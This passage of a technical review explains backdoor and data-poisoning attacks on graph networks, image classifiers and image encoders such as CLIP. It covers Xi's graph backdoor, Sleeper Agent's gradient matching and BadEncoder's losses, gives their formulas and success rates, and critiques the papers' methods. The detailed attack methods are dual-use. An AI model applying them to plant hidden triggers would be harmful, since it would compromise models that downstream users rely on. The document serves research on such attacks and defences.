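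The attack also starts from the honest weights, where the retention loss is already zero, so the training steps never change the weights. The look-ahead makes no difference either, because ∇_g ∇_θ *R* is zero. Read literally, the formulas describe a search for a subgraph that fools an honest model, which would be an adversarial example rather than a backdoor.

Xi and colleagues also adapt the attack to tasks where the model classifies single nodes in one large graph. The retention loss printed for this version does contain the trigger, but it covers only nodes more than *K* edges away from the trigger, where *K* is the number of layers. The trigger cannot affect those nodes, so the honest weights minimise this loss too.

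The experiments cannot have followed the formulas literally. When Xi and colleagues took more retention steps for each trigger update, the attack success rate fell and the model lost less clean accuracy. If the weights had stayed at their untampered values, the number of steps would have made no difference.

Two other documents give a different account of the inner problem. In the slides for their conference talk, Xi and colleagues insert triggers into graphs from the other classes, train the network on the poisoned set, and describe the inner loss only as "loss of GNNs", meaning graph neural networks. In *GraphBackdoor*, the encoder trains together with a classifier of its own to minimise

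(loss on triggered graphs labelled *t*) + *λ* × (loss on clean graphs with their true labels),

where *t* is the target class and *λ* sets the balance. This loss does depend on the trigger, and minimising it does plant a backdoor. A note with the code explains that the researchers switched from representations to labels because this was much simpler and worked about as well.

The released code still alternates between updating the generator and updating the model, but it has no look-ahead step and no periodic reset. There is little need for either, because the generator trains on essentially the same loss as the model. When both levels minimise the same loss, the nested problem becomes an ordinary joint minimisation over *g* and *θ*, and alternating updates are a standard way to solve it.

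The code is a simplified version, so it does not establish which inner loss produced the published results. The original experiments most likely also trained the model on triggered graphs, but with a loss defined on representations.

### Results with universal and fitted triggers

Xi and colleagues compared three kinds of trigger. The simplest is a universal subgraph in which every node is joined to every other and the attacker optimises only the features. The second is also universal, but the attacker optimises its edges too. The third is the full attack, which fits the trigger to each graph.

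In the table below, the attacker has 1% of the user's dataset, and the user retrains both the encoder and the classifier. AIDS and Toxicant are collections of molecules labelled as active or inactive. The last column gives the fall in clean accuracy, in percentage points, for the full attack.

| Pre-training data → user's task | Attack success rate, universal trigger, features only | Attack success rate, universal trigger, edges and features | Attack success rate, fitted trigger | Fall in clean accuracy |
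|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fingerprint → Fingerprint | 84.4% | 87.2% | 100% | 0.9 |
| Malware → Malware | 87.2% | 94.4% | 100% | 0.0 |
| Toxicant → AIDS | 89.4% | 95.5% | 98.0% | 1.4 |
| AIDS → Toxicant | 80.2% | 85.5% | 99.8% | 0.4 |
| ChEMBL → AIDS | 92.0% | 97.5% | 99.0% | 1.2 |
| ChEMBL → Toxicant | 83.5% | 86.0% | 96.4% | 0.1 |

Fitting the trigger helped in every case, most of all on Toxicant. With AIDS as the pre-training data, it reduced the attack's failure rate on triggered molecules from 14.5% to 0.2%.

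The full attack also needed less data. With 0.2% of Toxicant, about 21 molecules, it succeeded 94.3% of the time, compared with 73.5% and 77.8% for the universal triggers. With 0.2% of AIDS, four molecules, it succeeded 91.4% of the time. The attack loss needs at least one molecule from the target class, which makes up a fifth of AIDS. Four molecules picked at random would include none from that class about 41% of the time, so the sample was probably not purely random.

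Xi and colleagues suggest that encoders that transfer well to new tasks are more vulnerable, because their attacks seemed slightly more effective on the ready-made ChEMBL model than on the models they trained themselves. The results for the full attack are mixed. With the ChEMBL encoder, its success rate was one point higher on AIDS but 3.4 points lower on Toxicant.

A subgraph that works as a trigger may not correspond to a molecule anyone could make or a program that would run. Xi and colleagues tested this on an Android malware detector, allowing only triggers that preserved the apps' original functions. When the trigger could change only edges, preserving function lowered the attack's success rate from 97.2% to 94.3%. The dataset had only about 200 apps, so the difference amounts to a few apps at most.

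These success rates hardly fell when users retrained every layer, whereas Yao's backdoor disappeared as soon as the user retrained a layer below it. One possible reason is that the attacker's sample comes from the user's own dataset, so the user's training may have little left to change. Some of the effect may also not depend on the tampered weights. A search guided by labelled molecules could find subgraphs that any competent classifier associates with the target class, and these would work however the user trained the model. Testing the same triggers on a classifier built on the untampered encoder would help separate the two explanations, which comparing different triggers on tampered encoders cannot do. Jia and colleagues ran this test for their image triggers.

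### Replacing the classifier

The default downstream classifier was a single fully connected layer. To test whether the attack depended on this choice, Xi and colleagues replaced it in turn with three classifiers that are not neural networks. Naive Bayes treats each number in the representation as independent evidence about the class. A random forest has many decision trees vote, and gradient boosting adds up trees that each correct the errors of the earlier ones. The encoder was pre-trained on ChEMBL, and the task was Toxicant.

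| Classifier | Attack success rate, universal trigger, features only | Attack success rate, universal trigger, edges and features | Attack success rate, fitted trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected layer | 83.5% | 86.0% | 96.4% |
| Naive Bayes | 87.7% | 92.4% | 99.5% |
| Random forest | 85.8% | 88.0% | 90.1% |
| Gradient boosting | 82.5% | 89.3% | 94.0% |

Replacing the classifier never lowered the full attack's success rate by more than 6.3 percentage points. The fitted trigger's advantage over the better universal trigger carried over less reliably. It was 10.4 points with the fully connected layer but only 2.1 points with the random forest.

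These rates may include some molecules that already belonged to the target class, since the released code counts such inputs as successes. This would make little difference on Toxicant, where the target class is only 13% of the data. Even if all of those molecules counted as successes, the random forest would still have given the target label to about 88.6% of the others.

The test is also limited because neither kind of tree classifier can pass gradients back to the encoder, so a user cannot fine-tune the encoder through either, as they can through a fully connected layer. The tests with full retraining and the test with unfamiliar classifiers therefore each cover only part of what the attacker may not know.

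### The pseudo-linear argument

To explain the classifier's small effect, Xi and colleagues argue that most downstream classifiers are "pseudo-linear". They took the idea from *Model-Reuse Attacks on Deep Learning Systems* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2018), which shares two authors with their paper, Shouling Ji and Ting Wang. In that earlier work, Ji, Zhang and colleagues altered an encoder so that any system built on it would misclassify one particular input, such as a certain patient's skin image. The attacker had no pattern to add to other images, and had no data from the user's task except that input and one reference input from the target class.

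Here, a classifier is pseudo-linear if its output moves towards the target class in proportion to how far the altered encoder moves the input's representation in that direction. The attack can still fail against such a classifier, because the movement must be large enough to overcome the true class's lead, and the attacker does not know how large that lead is.

Ji and colleagues also found a case where the choice of classifier mattered a good deal. On skin images, the attack succeeded 98% of the time with a single fully connected layer and 99% with two. Adding a residual block, which has a shortcut around its layers, lowered the rate to 94%, and adding a convolutional layer lowered it to 80%. Of the altered encoders, 73% worked with all three alternative designs. On a speech recognition task, the lowest rate with any design was 91%, so the extra layers do not always weaken the attack so much.

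A single decision tree is not pseudo-linear, because it decides by thresholds. A random forest may come closer, since it combines many trees that split in different places. Only some of those trees split between two nearby representations, so most vote the same way on both, and the number that vote differently tends to grow with the distance between the representations. This may be why the attack still worked so often with a forest.

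The argument also concerns only the classifier, so it can explain why a trigger keeps working when the user puts a different classifier on the same encoder, but not why it keeps working when the user retrains the encoder. Ji and colleagues observed the latter in their own attack on skin images, where the success rate levelled off at about 96% however long the user retrained the whole system. They attribute the attack's effectiveness to the size of modern models, which have enough parameters to memorise one unusual input without changing their behaviour on others. As evidence, they removed half the filters from a face recognition model and found that the attack's success rate was 28% lower than with the full model.

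### The attacker's labelled sample

Unlike Ji's attacker, Xi's has a small labelled sample from the user's dataset, and can use it to train a stand-in for the user's classifier. The released code does this, so Xi and colleagues chose to define the losses on representations and were not forced to by the missing classifier.

*GraphBackdoor* measures success on the same classifier that it trains along with the encoder, so it does not test whether a backdoor trained on labels would work equally well on unfamiliar classifiers.

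Xi and colleagues suggest that an attacker without any task data could often synthesise some, but the attackers in their experiments used real samples. In the version for classifying single nodes, they also give the attacker the user's graph and classifier. Even so, the attack was less successful in this version, at 89.7% on a network of Bitcoin transactions and 69.1% on a network of Facebook pages. They suggest that the Facebook result was lower because the features in that dataset can only be 0 or 1, which leaves the attacker less room to adjust them.

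### Later attacks on graph networks

Many of the later attacks that Yang and colleagues list require control of only the training data. The attacker then cannot set the weights and may not know what kind of network the victim will train. In *Transferable Graph Backdoor Attack* (2022), the same poisoned training set planted backdoors in four kinds of graph network, in tests on four datasets. This is broader transfer than in Xi's classifier test, which always used the encoder that the attacker had prepared.

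Other researchers studied encoders that learn without labels. *Graph Contrastive Backdoor Attacks* (2023) points out that earlier graph attacks do not suit contrastive learning because they plant the backdoor by changing labels, which contrastive learning does not use. The released version of Xi's attack has this limitation. The version based on representations needs labels only to separate the target class from the rest. Later attacks on image encoders ran a nested search on unlabelled data.

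## Sleeper Agent, which replaces most retraining with gradient matching

Xi's attacker trained the model and released its weights. In the next two attacks, the attacker can only alter training examples, so the inner part of the nested problem is the victim's training. Unlike Gu's stamped images, the altered examples keep their correct labels and do not contain the trigger.

### Hidden triggers in a known encoder

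Saha, Subramanya and Pirsiavash introduced the idea in *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019). Their attacker knows which encoder *f* the victim will use, and the victim keeps it fixed and trains only a new classifier. The attacker adds the trigger to an image *x* from a source class, say a dog. They then take a correctly labelled image *r* from the target class, say a cat, and look for a slightly altered version *z* that minimises

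||*f(z) − f(T(x))*||²,

with a limit on how far any pixel of *z* may differ from *r*.

The altered image still looks like a cat and has the label "cat", but its representation is close to that of a dog with the trigger. A classifier trained on enough of these images learns to label that region as "cat". When the attacker adds the trigger to a new image of a dog, its representation falls in the same region, so the classifier labels it "cat". Saha's attack extends the target class to include the region where triggered images already fall, whereas Yao's latent backdoor changed the encoder to move triggered images to the target class.

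This works only while the encoder stays the same. Suppose an encoder adds two features of an image, so the inputs (3, 1) and (1, 3) both have the representation 4. If a newly trained encoder gives the second feature half as much weight, the representations become 3.5 and 2.5 and no longer match. A victim who trains from scratch starts from random weights and ends up with a different encoder from the attacker's. As with Yao's backdoor, the training data contains no triggered images to preserve the match.

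*Sleeper Agent* (Souri, Fowl and colleagues, 2021) compared its attack with the hidden-trigger attack by poisoning 1% of CIFAR-10 and training three common kinds of image network from scratch. The hidden-trigger attack had success rates between 3.50% and 5.02%. The Sleeper Agent attack averaged 80.47% on the same pairs of classes and with the same limit on pixel changes.

### The cosine objective

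Training lowers a loss by repeatedly moving the weights a small step against its gradient. Training on dog images that contain the trigger and are labelled as cats would teach the model the backdoor directly. Sleeper Agent instead alters correctly labelled cat images until their gradient points in nearly the same direction as that of the mislabelled dog images.

Let *F* be a surrogate model, which the attacker trains as a stand-in for the victim's, and let *θ* be its weights. Two gradients with respect to *θ* matter:

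- *v* is the gradient of the average of *ℓ(t, F(T(x)))* over images *x* from the source class. It is the gradient that would teach the backdoor.
- *u* is the gradient of the average of *ℓ(t, F(r + δ))* over the poisoned images, where *r* is an original image of the target class and *δ* is the change made to it.

The attacker holds *θ* fixed and searches for the changes *δ* that minimise

1 − (*u · v*) / (||*u*|| ||*v*||).

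The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients, so the objective is zero when they point the same way.

Suppose the model has only two weights, with *u* = (3, 4) and *v* = (4, 3). Then *u · v* = 12 + 12 = 24, and both gradients have length 5. The cosine is 24/25 = 0.96, so the objective is 1 − 0.96 = 0.04. A training step of size 0.01 on the poisoned cats lowers the backdoor loss by about 0.01 × 24 = 0.24, which is 96% of the roughly 0.25 reduction from a step of the same size on the triggered dogs. If *u* were (3, −4), the cosine would be zero and the step on the poisoned cats would leave the backdoor loss almost unchanged.

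*Witches' Brew* (Geiping, 2020) introduced gradient matching and used it to make networks trained from scratch, including some trained on ImageNet, misclassify one chosen test image without modifying that image. Souri and colleagues average *v* over many triggered images, so the poisoned data should also work on images the attacker has never seen.

Saha's attack is a special case of gradient matching. *Friendly Noise against Adversarial Noise* (2022), a paper on defending against poisoned data, describes matching gradients as equivalent to matching representations in transfer learning. Matching representations also matches gradients when the encoder is frozen, because the classifier receives only the representation. Two images with the same representation and label therefore produce the same gradient for the classifier's weights, with a cosine similarity of 1.

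When the victim trains every layer, most of the weights are in the encoder, and their gradients depend on its intermediate activations as well as its final output. An altered cat image and a triggered dog image may have the same final representation but different intermediate activations, and so push the early layers in different directions. The cosine objective includes these gradient directions, which Saha's objective does not control.

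### Choosing images and retraining the surrogate

A high cosine is not enough, because it does not depend on the vectors' lengths. If *u* were (0.3, 0.4), its cosine with *v* would still be 0.96, but the same training step would lower the backdoor loss by only 0.024. The poisoned images are a small part of the training set, so if their gradients are short, the clean images' gradients could easily outweigh them.

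Souri and colleagues therefore poison the target-class images that have the largest gradients in the surrogate. With the usual classification loss, these tend to be images for which the surrogate gives the correct label a low probability.

The other difficulty is that both gradients depend on *θ*. The attacker first trains the surrogate on clean data, but the victim will train on poisoned data and pass through different weights. Changes fitted closely to the clean surrogate may match poorly later in training. Souri and colleagues therefore pause the search periodically, retrain the surrogate on the current poisoned data, and continue with the new weights. Xi and colleagues described periodic resets for much the same reason.

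The search on CIFAR-10 made 250 updates to the poisoned images but needed only five full training runs, one at the start and four during the search.

An ablation, which removes parts of a method to see what each contributes, showed that both additions mattered. The victim and surrogate were ResNet-18 networks, and the attacker poisoned 1% of CIFAR-10.

| Version of the attack | Attack success rate |
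|---|---|
| Gradient matching, trigger always in one corner | 19.25% |
| Gradient matching, trigger at random positions | 33.95% |
| Random positions and retraining | 59.42% |
| Random positions and selected images | 63.49% |
| Random positions, retraining and selected images | 85.27% |

With selected images, two retrainings raised the success rate from 63.49% to 70.66%, four raised it to 85.27%, and eight raised it to 86.48%. Each figure has a margin of about ±6 points, so the gain from four retrainings is fairly clear, but the difference between four and eight could be due to chance. On ImageNet, two retrainings raised the success rate from 22% to 44%.

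Souri and colleagues also tracked the cosine while victims trained and found it was much higher with the full attack than with the version without retraining or image selection. This supports their explanation that retraining helps by making the surrogate's gradients more like the victim's.

### Results when the architecture is known

In the main tests, the attacker knew the victim's architecture but not its random starting weights. The attacker could change each pixel by at most 16/255, about 6% of the brightness range. The trigger was a coloured patch covering 6.25% of the picture. The attack's success rate was 85.27% on ResNet-18, 72.92% on MobileNetV2 and 75.15% on VGG11. Clean accuracy fell by at most 0.3 percentage points.

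Souri and colleagues measured success only on triggered images from the source class, so images of the target class cannot inflate the rate. The backdoor is also narrower than those in the earlier attacks. It is meant to make the classifier label triggered images of one class, such as dogs, as another, such as cats. The success rates do not measure the trigger's effect on other classes, such as ships.

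The success rate depended heavily on how much the attacker could change. It was 24.71% with 50 poisoned images out of 50,000, 72.48% with 250, and the 85.27% above with 500. Halving the permitted change to each pixel lowered it to 37.32%. It was 41.90% when the poisoned images came from all ten classes instead of just the target class, and tripling the number of those images raised it to 66.51%.

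Success rates varied widely around these averages. In one set of 24 runs, each with a new random patch and a new pair of classes, the mean was 82.05% with a standard error of 5.80 points, which implies a standard deviation of about 28 points. In the main test on ResNet-18, most runs had success rates above 95%, so a minority with much lower rates must have pulled the average down. Souri and colleagues suggest that some classes are harder to attack because their objects fill the picture and dominate it even when the patch is present.

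On ImageNet, the attacker poisoned about 500 images, or 0.05% of the training set, and the attack succeeded 44% of the time on ResNet-18 and 41% on MobileNetV2. Clean accuracy appeared to fall by 1.9 and 3.3 percentage points, but the clean figures seem to come from ready-made models, while the researchers trained the poisoned models themselves. Different training procedures may explain some of the gap, especially as so few images were poisoned.

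Some defences reduced the backdoor's effect. The spectral signatures defence identifies training images whose representations stand out along the main directions of variation. Removing those images and retraining lowered the attack's success rate on CIFAR-10 from 85.27% to 37.17% and lowered clean accuracy by about 2.4 points. Differentially private training, which limits how much any one example can influence the model, lowered the success rate to 13.14%, but clean accuracy dropped to 70%.

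### Transfer to unseen architectures

The attack was much weaker when the attacker did not know the architecture. The table gives success rates on CIFAR-10, again with 1% of the images poisoned. A dash marks a combination that Souri and colleagues did not report in this comparison.

| Surrogates | ResNet-18 victim | MobileNetV2 victim | VGG11 victim |
|---|---|---|---|
| One, same architecture as the victim, retrained | 85.27% | 72.92% | 75.15% |
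| One ResNet-18, retrained | – | 29.10% | 31.96% |
| Two MobileNetV2 and two ResNet-34, not retrained | 70.30% | – | 46.48% |
| Four, from the two architectures other than the victim's, not retrained | 63.11% | 42.40% | 55.28% |
| Six, including the victim's architecture, not retrained | 68.46% | 67.28% | 85.37% |

Poisoned data made with a single ResNet-18 worked on fewer than a third of triggered images when the final classifier was a MobileNetV2 or VGG11. Using four surrogates, without retraining them, raised the success rate by 13 percentage points on MobileNetV2 and 23 on VGG11. A change that aligns the gradients in several different networks is presumably less likely to depend on the peculiarities of any one.

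The success rate also depends on the surrogate. A single VGG11 surrogate gave a success rate of 57.47% on a ResNet-18 victim, far higher than a ResNet-18 surrogate gave on a VGG11 victim. The 70.30% in the table may be partly due to the similarity between ResNet-34 and ResNet-18, which are two sizes of the same design.

Some of the gain could also come from having more surrogates rather than more varied ones. When the victim was a ResNet-18 and the attacker used only ResNet-18 surrogates without retraining, going from one surrogate to four raised the success rate from 63.49% to 74.81%. But a single ResNet-18 surrogate works much less well against other architectures than against its own, so variety probably accounts for a good part of the improvement.

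In all these tests, the attacker trained the surrogates on the same dataset as the victim and could see every clean image and its label. The tests therefore cover attackers who don't know the victim's architecture or training run, but not attackers who don't know the data or the task.

### Other ways to handle the inner problem

Gradient matching avoids calculating how a change to the data would affect the trained weights. Other methods calculate this effect, with different compromises between accuracy and the amount of computation.

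For simple models, the calculation can be exact. Early poisoning attacks targeted support vector machines and logistic regression, whose training problems are convex. If the training loss is strongly convex, it has a single lowest point *θ\**, where its gradient is zero. A small change *dδ* to the data moves that point by

*dθ\** = −*H*⁻¹ *C dδ*,

where *H* holds the second derivatives of the training loss in the weights, and *C* holds its mixed derivatives in the weights and the data. In the earlier example with the inner loss (*θ* − 0.5*g*)²/2, *H* is 1 and *C* is −0.5. The formula shows that raising the trigger *g* by 1 moves the trained weight by 0.5, which is correct, and no simulated training was needed.

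This method, called implicit differentiation, can work when the user freezes the encoder and trains a regularised linear classifier, because that problem is strongly convex. It is much harder to apply to a whole network. With ten million weights, *H* has 100 trillion entries, so researchers must approximate its inverse. The training loss is also not convex, so the formula is no longer guaranteed to hold.

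*MetaPoison* (2020) approximates the inner problem by unrolling it. The attacker runs a few steps of training, records the calculation, and works backwards through it to find how the poisoned data affected the result. Xi's look-ahead does this with one step, while *MetaPoison* uses several and starts them from different points in training so that the poisoned data suits more than one stage. Each update takes little computation compared with a full training run, but the gradient leaves out whatever happens after the last unrolled step.

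The paper also argues that a perfect solution for one model matters less to an attacker than one that works on new networks with different starting weights. Souri's results with several surrogates are consistent with this, so an approximate gradient that holds for many networks may be more useful than an exact one for the wrong network.

Computing gradients through an entire training run was long impractical for large models because it required too much storage. The calculation applies the chain rule backwards from the end of training and uses the model's state at every step, so the obvious method saves every state. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent*, save only some of the states and recreate the others by rerunning parts of the training. For a run of *n* steps, the number of states they store grows in proportion to *k* log_*k*(*n*),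 and they run the training 1 + log_*k*(*n*) times, where *k* is a number they choose.

With 1,024 steps and *k* = 32, for example, log_*k*(*n*) is 2, so the method stores around 64 states instead of 1,024 and runs the training three times. At that rate, 250 updates to the poisoned data would take 750 training runs, compared with Sleeper Agent's five. Working backwards through training steps that themselves contain a backward pass adds further computation.

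Exact gradients were also unhelpful at first, because with ordinary training routines they were often infinite or changed too abruptly to guide a search. Engstrom and colleagues had to alter the routine so that the trained model responded more smoothly to changes in the data. They could then calculate useful gradients for models with up to two billion parameters.

Engstrom and colleagues tested the method on a poisoning attack meant to lower a model's overall accuracy, which is not a backdoor. Replacing 1,000 of 40,000 CIFAR-10 training images reduced accuracy from 92.4% to 78%, while the strongest earlier attack lowered it by less than one percentage point under the same limits. An attacker cannot make the victim use the smoother training routine, so they also tested the poisoned images with an ordinary one, and accuracy still fell from 92.8% to 82.6%.

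These figures are not directly comparable with Sleeper Agent's, because Engstrom's attacker could change images beyond recognition and also change their labels. Still, the results show that following the whole training run can find poisoned data that methods using less computation miss, at least for this goal.

| Method | What the attacker calculates | Training needed | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
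| Implicit differentiation | How the fully trained weights respond to the data | One complete solution per update, plus a very large system of equations | Exact only for simple models |
| Unrolling | How the next few training steps respond | A few steps per update | Leaves out later training |
| Gradient matching | Which way the poisoned data pushes the current weights | None for most updates, with a few full retrainings in total | Never calculates where training will end |
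| Gradients through a whole run | How the result of one particular run responds | Several full runs per update | Expensive, and needs a smooth training routine |

### Optimising the trigger as well

Sleeper Agent optimises the changes to the training images but not the trigger, which can be any patch. An attacker who also trains the model can optimise both. Pang and colleagues compared three versions of the BadNets attack in their benchmark. One used a fixed trigger, one optimised the trigger before training the model, and one optimised the trigger and the model together.

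The joint version worked best, especially with faint triggers. When the trigger was 90% transparent, the success rate was over 60% higher than with a fixed trigger. This probably means percentage points, since the benchmark generally uses "%" for such differences.

Complete attacks from the same benchmark ranked similarly. On CIFAR-10, with a 3×3-pixel trigger at 80% transparency, BadNets succeeded 72.4% of the time. TrojanNN, which optimises its trigger beforehand, reached 91.5%, and an attack that optimises trigger and model jointly reached 100%. On ten ImageNet classes, with a larger trigger, BadNets and TrojanNN were close to the chance rate of 10%, while the joint attack reached 96.6%. These attacks also differ in other ways, so comparing the three versions of BadNets is fairer.

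The order reversed when Pang and colleagues moved the backdoored models from ImageNet to a user's data from CIFAR-10. BadNets then succeeded 77.0% of the time, TrojanNN 26.9% and the joint attack 14.3%. They suggest that optimising the trigger and the model fits both too closely to the original data. This is only one pair of datasets, but an attacker who does not know the user's data could lose more from that close fit than they gain from a stronger trigger.

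Optimising the trigger can also save training time. In *TooBad*, Truong and Le (2026) planted backdoors in diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise. They first searched for a trigger that made the clean model produce something close to the attacker's chosen image, and then changed the weights. Planting the backdoor took 3 to 5 epochs, compared with 30 to 50 for earlier attacks.

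The trigger search took about five minutes, and 50 epochs of training took about two hours. Five epochs take only about 12 minutes, so the search makes up nearly a third of the 17-minute total. Truong and Le call the search time negligible, which is reasonable next to two hours. With the search included, the attack was still about seven times faster than one that needs 50 epochs.

These timings fit Yao's suggestion that a well-chosen trigger makes the weights easier to train, but they come from image-generating models, where there is no downstream classifier for the backdoor to affect.

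## BadEncoder, one altered image encoder for many tasks

The attacker in Sleeper Agent had to anticipate how someone else's training would respond to altered images. An attacker who releases the encoder itself can skip this step if the user keeps the encoder fixed. Jia and colleagues took this approach in BadEncoder, using image encoders trained without labels. They wanted one altered encoder to create backdoors in the classifiers of many users with different tasks.

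The attacker may be the company that trained the encoder or a third party who alters a clean one. For each backdoor, the attacker chooses a task, a target class and a trigger, and finds one or more reference inputs online. They also need a set of unlabelled images. They do not see the user's data or influence how the user trains the classifier.

### The three losses

As before, *f₀* is the honest encoder, *f* the altered one, *T(x)* an image with the trigger and *r* a reference input. Let *s* be cosine similarity, which is 1 when two representations point the same way. The attacker starts from *f₀* and changes its weights to lower a weighted sum of three losses:

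*L₀* = − average of *s(f(T(x)), f(r))*,

*L₁* = − average of *s(f(r), f₀(r))*,

*L₂* = − average of *s(f(x), f₀(x))*,

where *x* ranges over the unlabelled images. *L₀* makes triggered images resemble the reference, *L₁* makes the reference keep its old representation, and *L₂* does the same for clean images.

*L₁* is necessary because *L₀* controls only where triggered images lie relative to the reference. Suppose a representation has two numbers, so its direction is an angle, and the user's classifier labels everything below 45° as a truck. The clean encoder puts the reference truck at 10° and triggered images at 90°. If both move to 50°, *L₀* is at its minimum, but the classifier gives them another label. *L₁* keeps the reference near 10°, so the triggered images have to move there to minimize *L₀*.

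Small errors in these two losses can add up. A similarity of 0.99 corresponds to an angle of about 8°. If a triggered image is 8° from the reference, and the reference has moved 8° from its old position, the triggered image may be up to 16° from that old position, a similarity of 0.96.

*L₂* protects the user's clean accuracy. Yao's latent backdoor used a classification loss for this, which required labels. None of Jia's losses requires labels or depends on the result of another training run, so the attacker solves an ordinary optimisation problem rather than a nested one.

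### Results on six pairs of datasets

Jia and colleagues pre-trained one encoder on CIFAR-10 and another on STL-10, which also contains pictures in ten classes. They then built classifiers for other datasets, including SVHN (house numbers) and GTSRB (German traffic signs). Each classifier was a small neural network with two hidden layers. The trigger was a white square in the bottom right corner, covering about a tenth of the picture. The attacker had one reference input.

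| Pre-training data → user's task | Attack success rate, honest encoder | Attack success rate, altered encoder | Clean accuracy, honest encoder | Clean accuracy, altered encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 → GTSRB | 2.79% | 98.64% | 81.84% | 82.27% |
| CIFAR-10 → SVHN | 37.53% | 99.14% | 58.50% | 69.32% |
| CIFAR-10 → STL-10 | 10.38% | 99.73% | 76.14% | 76.18% |
| STL-10 → GTSRB | 1.67% | 95.04% | 76.12% | 76.63% |
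| STL-10 → SVHN | 46.11% | 97.64% | 55.35% | 65.59% |
| STL-10 → CIFAR-10 | 12.30% | 98.51% | 86.77% | 86.55% |

The tests with the untampered encoder used the same white square, so comparing the results shows how much the tampering contributed. Tampering raised the attack success rate by 86 to 96 percentage points on the four pairs without SVHN. On the two SVHN pairs, it added only 62 and 52 points, because classifiers using the untampered encoder already assigned many triggered images to the target class, the most common digit.

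Jia and colleagues also tested each altered encoder on the tasks it did not target. Outside SVHN, clean accuracy never changed by more than 0.8 points. On SVHN it rose by between 8.5 and 10.8 points, even when the attacker had targeted another task. They suspect that the extra training produced features better suited to these photographs, which often have distracting digits at the sides. The encoder's treatment of SVHN's house numbers evidently changed a good deal. *L₂* gives limited protection against such changes because it only preserves representations of the attacker's unlabelled images, which were of everyday objects.

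The unlabelled images do not have to resemble the encoder's training data. When the attack used 10,000 pictures of food, the CIFAR-10 encoder's attack success rate was 98.15% on STL-10, 93.27% on traffic signs and 84.80% on house numbers. With the same number of images from CIFAR-10 itself, the rate was at least 98% on all three.

One encoder could also hold three backdoors, each triggered by a square of a different colour and position. Every success rate was above 99.7% when the backdoors targeted three classes of STL-10. When they targeted three separate tasks, the rates were 93.35% on traffic signs and 100% on the other two. Yao's attack also worked with three targets but weakened at nine, so these tests do not show how many backdoors one encoder can hold.

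### Removing one loss at a time

To see what each loss contributes, Jia and colleagues removed them in turn from the attack on STL-10.

| Loss removed | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.18% | 99.73% |
| *L₀*, triggered images resemble the reference | 76.48% | 9.48% |
| *L₁*, the reference keeps its representation | 75.85% | 59.15% |
| *L₂*, clean images keep theirs | 50.08% | 9.09% |

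Without *L₀*, nothing ties the trigger to the target, and the success rate is about the same as with the honest encoder. Without *L₁*, triggered images still move towards the reference, but the reference can drift. The 59.15% success rate suggests that the triggered images ended up close to a boundary between classes, with some on either side.

The effect of removing *L₂* is less obvious, since its purpose is to keep the attack hidden. The other two losses would both be at their minimum if the encoder gave every image the reference's old representation. The encoder did not go that far, but Jia and colleagues found that the classifier became inaccurate enough to mislabel the reference itself, so triggered images also failed to receive the label the attacker intended.

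### Dependence on the reference image

A reference can also fail when all three losses are in place. Jia and colleagues ran the attack on STL-10 with each of three truck pictures from the internet, and the success rates were 99.73%, 11.64% and 0.23%. The user's classifier recognised the first picture as a truck and mislabelled the other two.

The 0.23% is well below the 10.38% measured with the white square on the clean encoder. A tenth of the test images are trucks, so the trigger must have made the classifier mislabel nearly all of those too. The backdoor had a strong effect, but it sent images to a class the attacker had not chosen.

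The results in the earlier tables leave out this risk because Jia and colleagues assume for those tables that the classifier labels the reference correctly. A real attacker cannot check this in advance, and picking one of the three trucks at random would give an expected success rate of only 37%.

Using all three trucks gave a success rate of 99.24%. Jia and colleagues conclude that the attack works once the classifier labels at least one reference correctly, but the losses do not guarantee that one correct label is enough. If the references stay where they are, *L₀* pulls triggered images towards their average direction. In the two-number example, references at 0°, 80° and 100° have an average direction of about 63°. The classifier would not label an image at 63° as a truck, even though it labels the reference at 0° correctly. More references make the attack less dependent on any one picture,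 but a single test with three trucks does not show that one good reference is always enough.

### The ImageNet and CLIP encoders

Jia and colleagues also altered the image encoder of OpenAI's CLIP and an encoder that Google had trained on ImageNet. They had no access to CLIP's training data, so they used CIFAR-10 for the unlabelled images.

CLIP also has a text encoder, which lets users classify images without training anything. In this method, called zero-shot classification, the user writes a sentence for each class, such as "A photo of a truck", and the classifier chooses the class whose sentence has the highest cosine similarity to the image.

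| Encoder and classifier | User's task | Attack success rate, honest encoder | Attack success rate, altered encoder | Clean accuracy, honest encoder | Clean accuracy, altered encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, trained classifier | GTSRB | 5.47% | 98.93% | 76.53% | 78.42% |
| ImageNet, trained classifier | STL-10 | 10.24% | 99.99% | 95.66% | 95.68% |
| ImageNet, trained classifier | SVHN | 32.28% | 99.93% | 72.55% | 73.77% |
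| CLIP, trained classifier | GTSRB | 5.37% | 99.33% | 82.36% | 82.14% |
| CLIP, trained classifier | STL-10 | 10.00% | 99.81% | 97.09% | 96.69% |
| CLIP, trained classifier | SVHN | 20.79% | 99.99% | 70.60% | 70.27% |
| CLIP, zero-shot | GTSRB | 1.96% | 99.82% | 29.83% | 29.84% |
| CLIP, zero-shot | STL-10 | 10.08% | 99.96% | 94.60% | 92.80% |
| CLIP, zero-shot | SVHN | 53.55% | 100.00% | 11.73% | 11.16% |

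A zero-shot classifier compares only the directions of representations, as Jia's losses do, so the possible mismatch between cosine similarity and distance does not arise. However, clean accuracy is harder to preserve because the sentences' representations stay fixed, whereas a trained classifier can adapt to small changes in the encoder. The largest loss of clean accuracy in the table was in the zero-shot test on STL-10, where the error rate rose from 5.4% to 7.2%.

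The zero-shot result on house numbers is almost meaningless. The clean classifier was hardly better than guessing among ten digits, and it already assigned more than half of the triggered images to the target. The target was zero and the most common digit is one, so a common target class does not explain this. A poor classifier that favours one label can also inflate the success rate.

### Why a white square was enough

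Yao's and Xi's attackers searched for a trigger, but Jia's did not. If the encoder's weights are fixed, the trigger alone has to move an image's representation to the target. An attacker who can change the weights can use *L₀* to train the encoder to recognise the trigger and respond to it, so the trigger mainly has to be easy to tell apart from ordinary image content. A white square always placed in the same corner is enough, and a random pattern worked equally well, with a success rate of 100%.

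Jia and colleagues point out that an attacker could optimise the square's colours and position together with the weights, but they left this for later work because the plain square already succeeded. With the CIFAR-10 encoder, a square 3 pixels wide was enough to attack house-number classification, but attacking traffic-sign classification required one 10 pixels wide.

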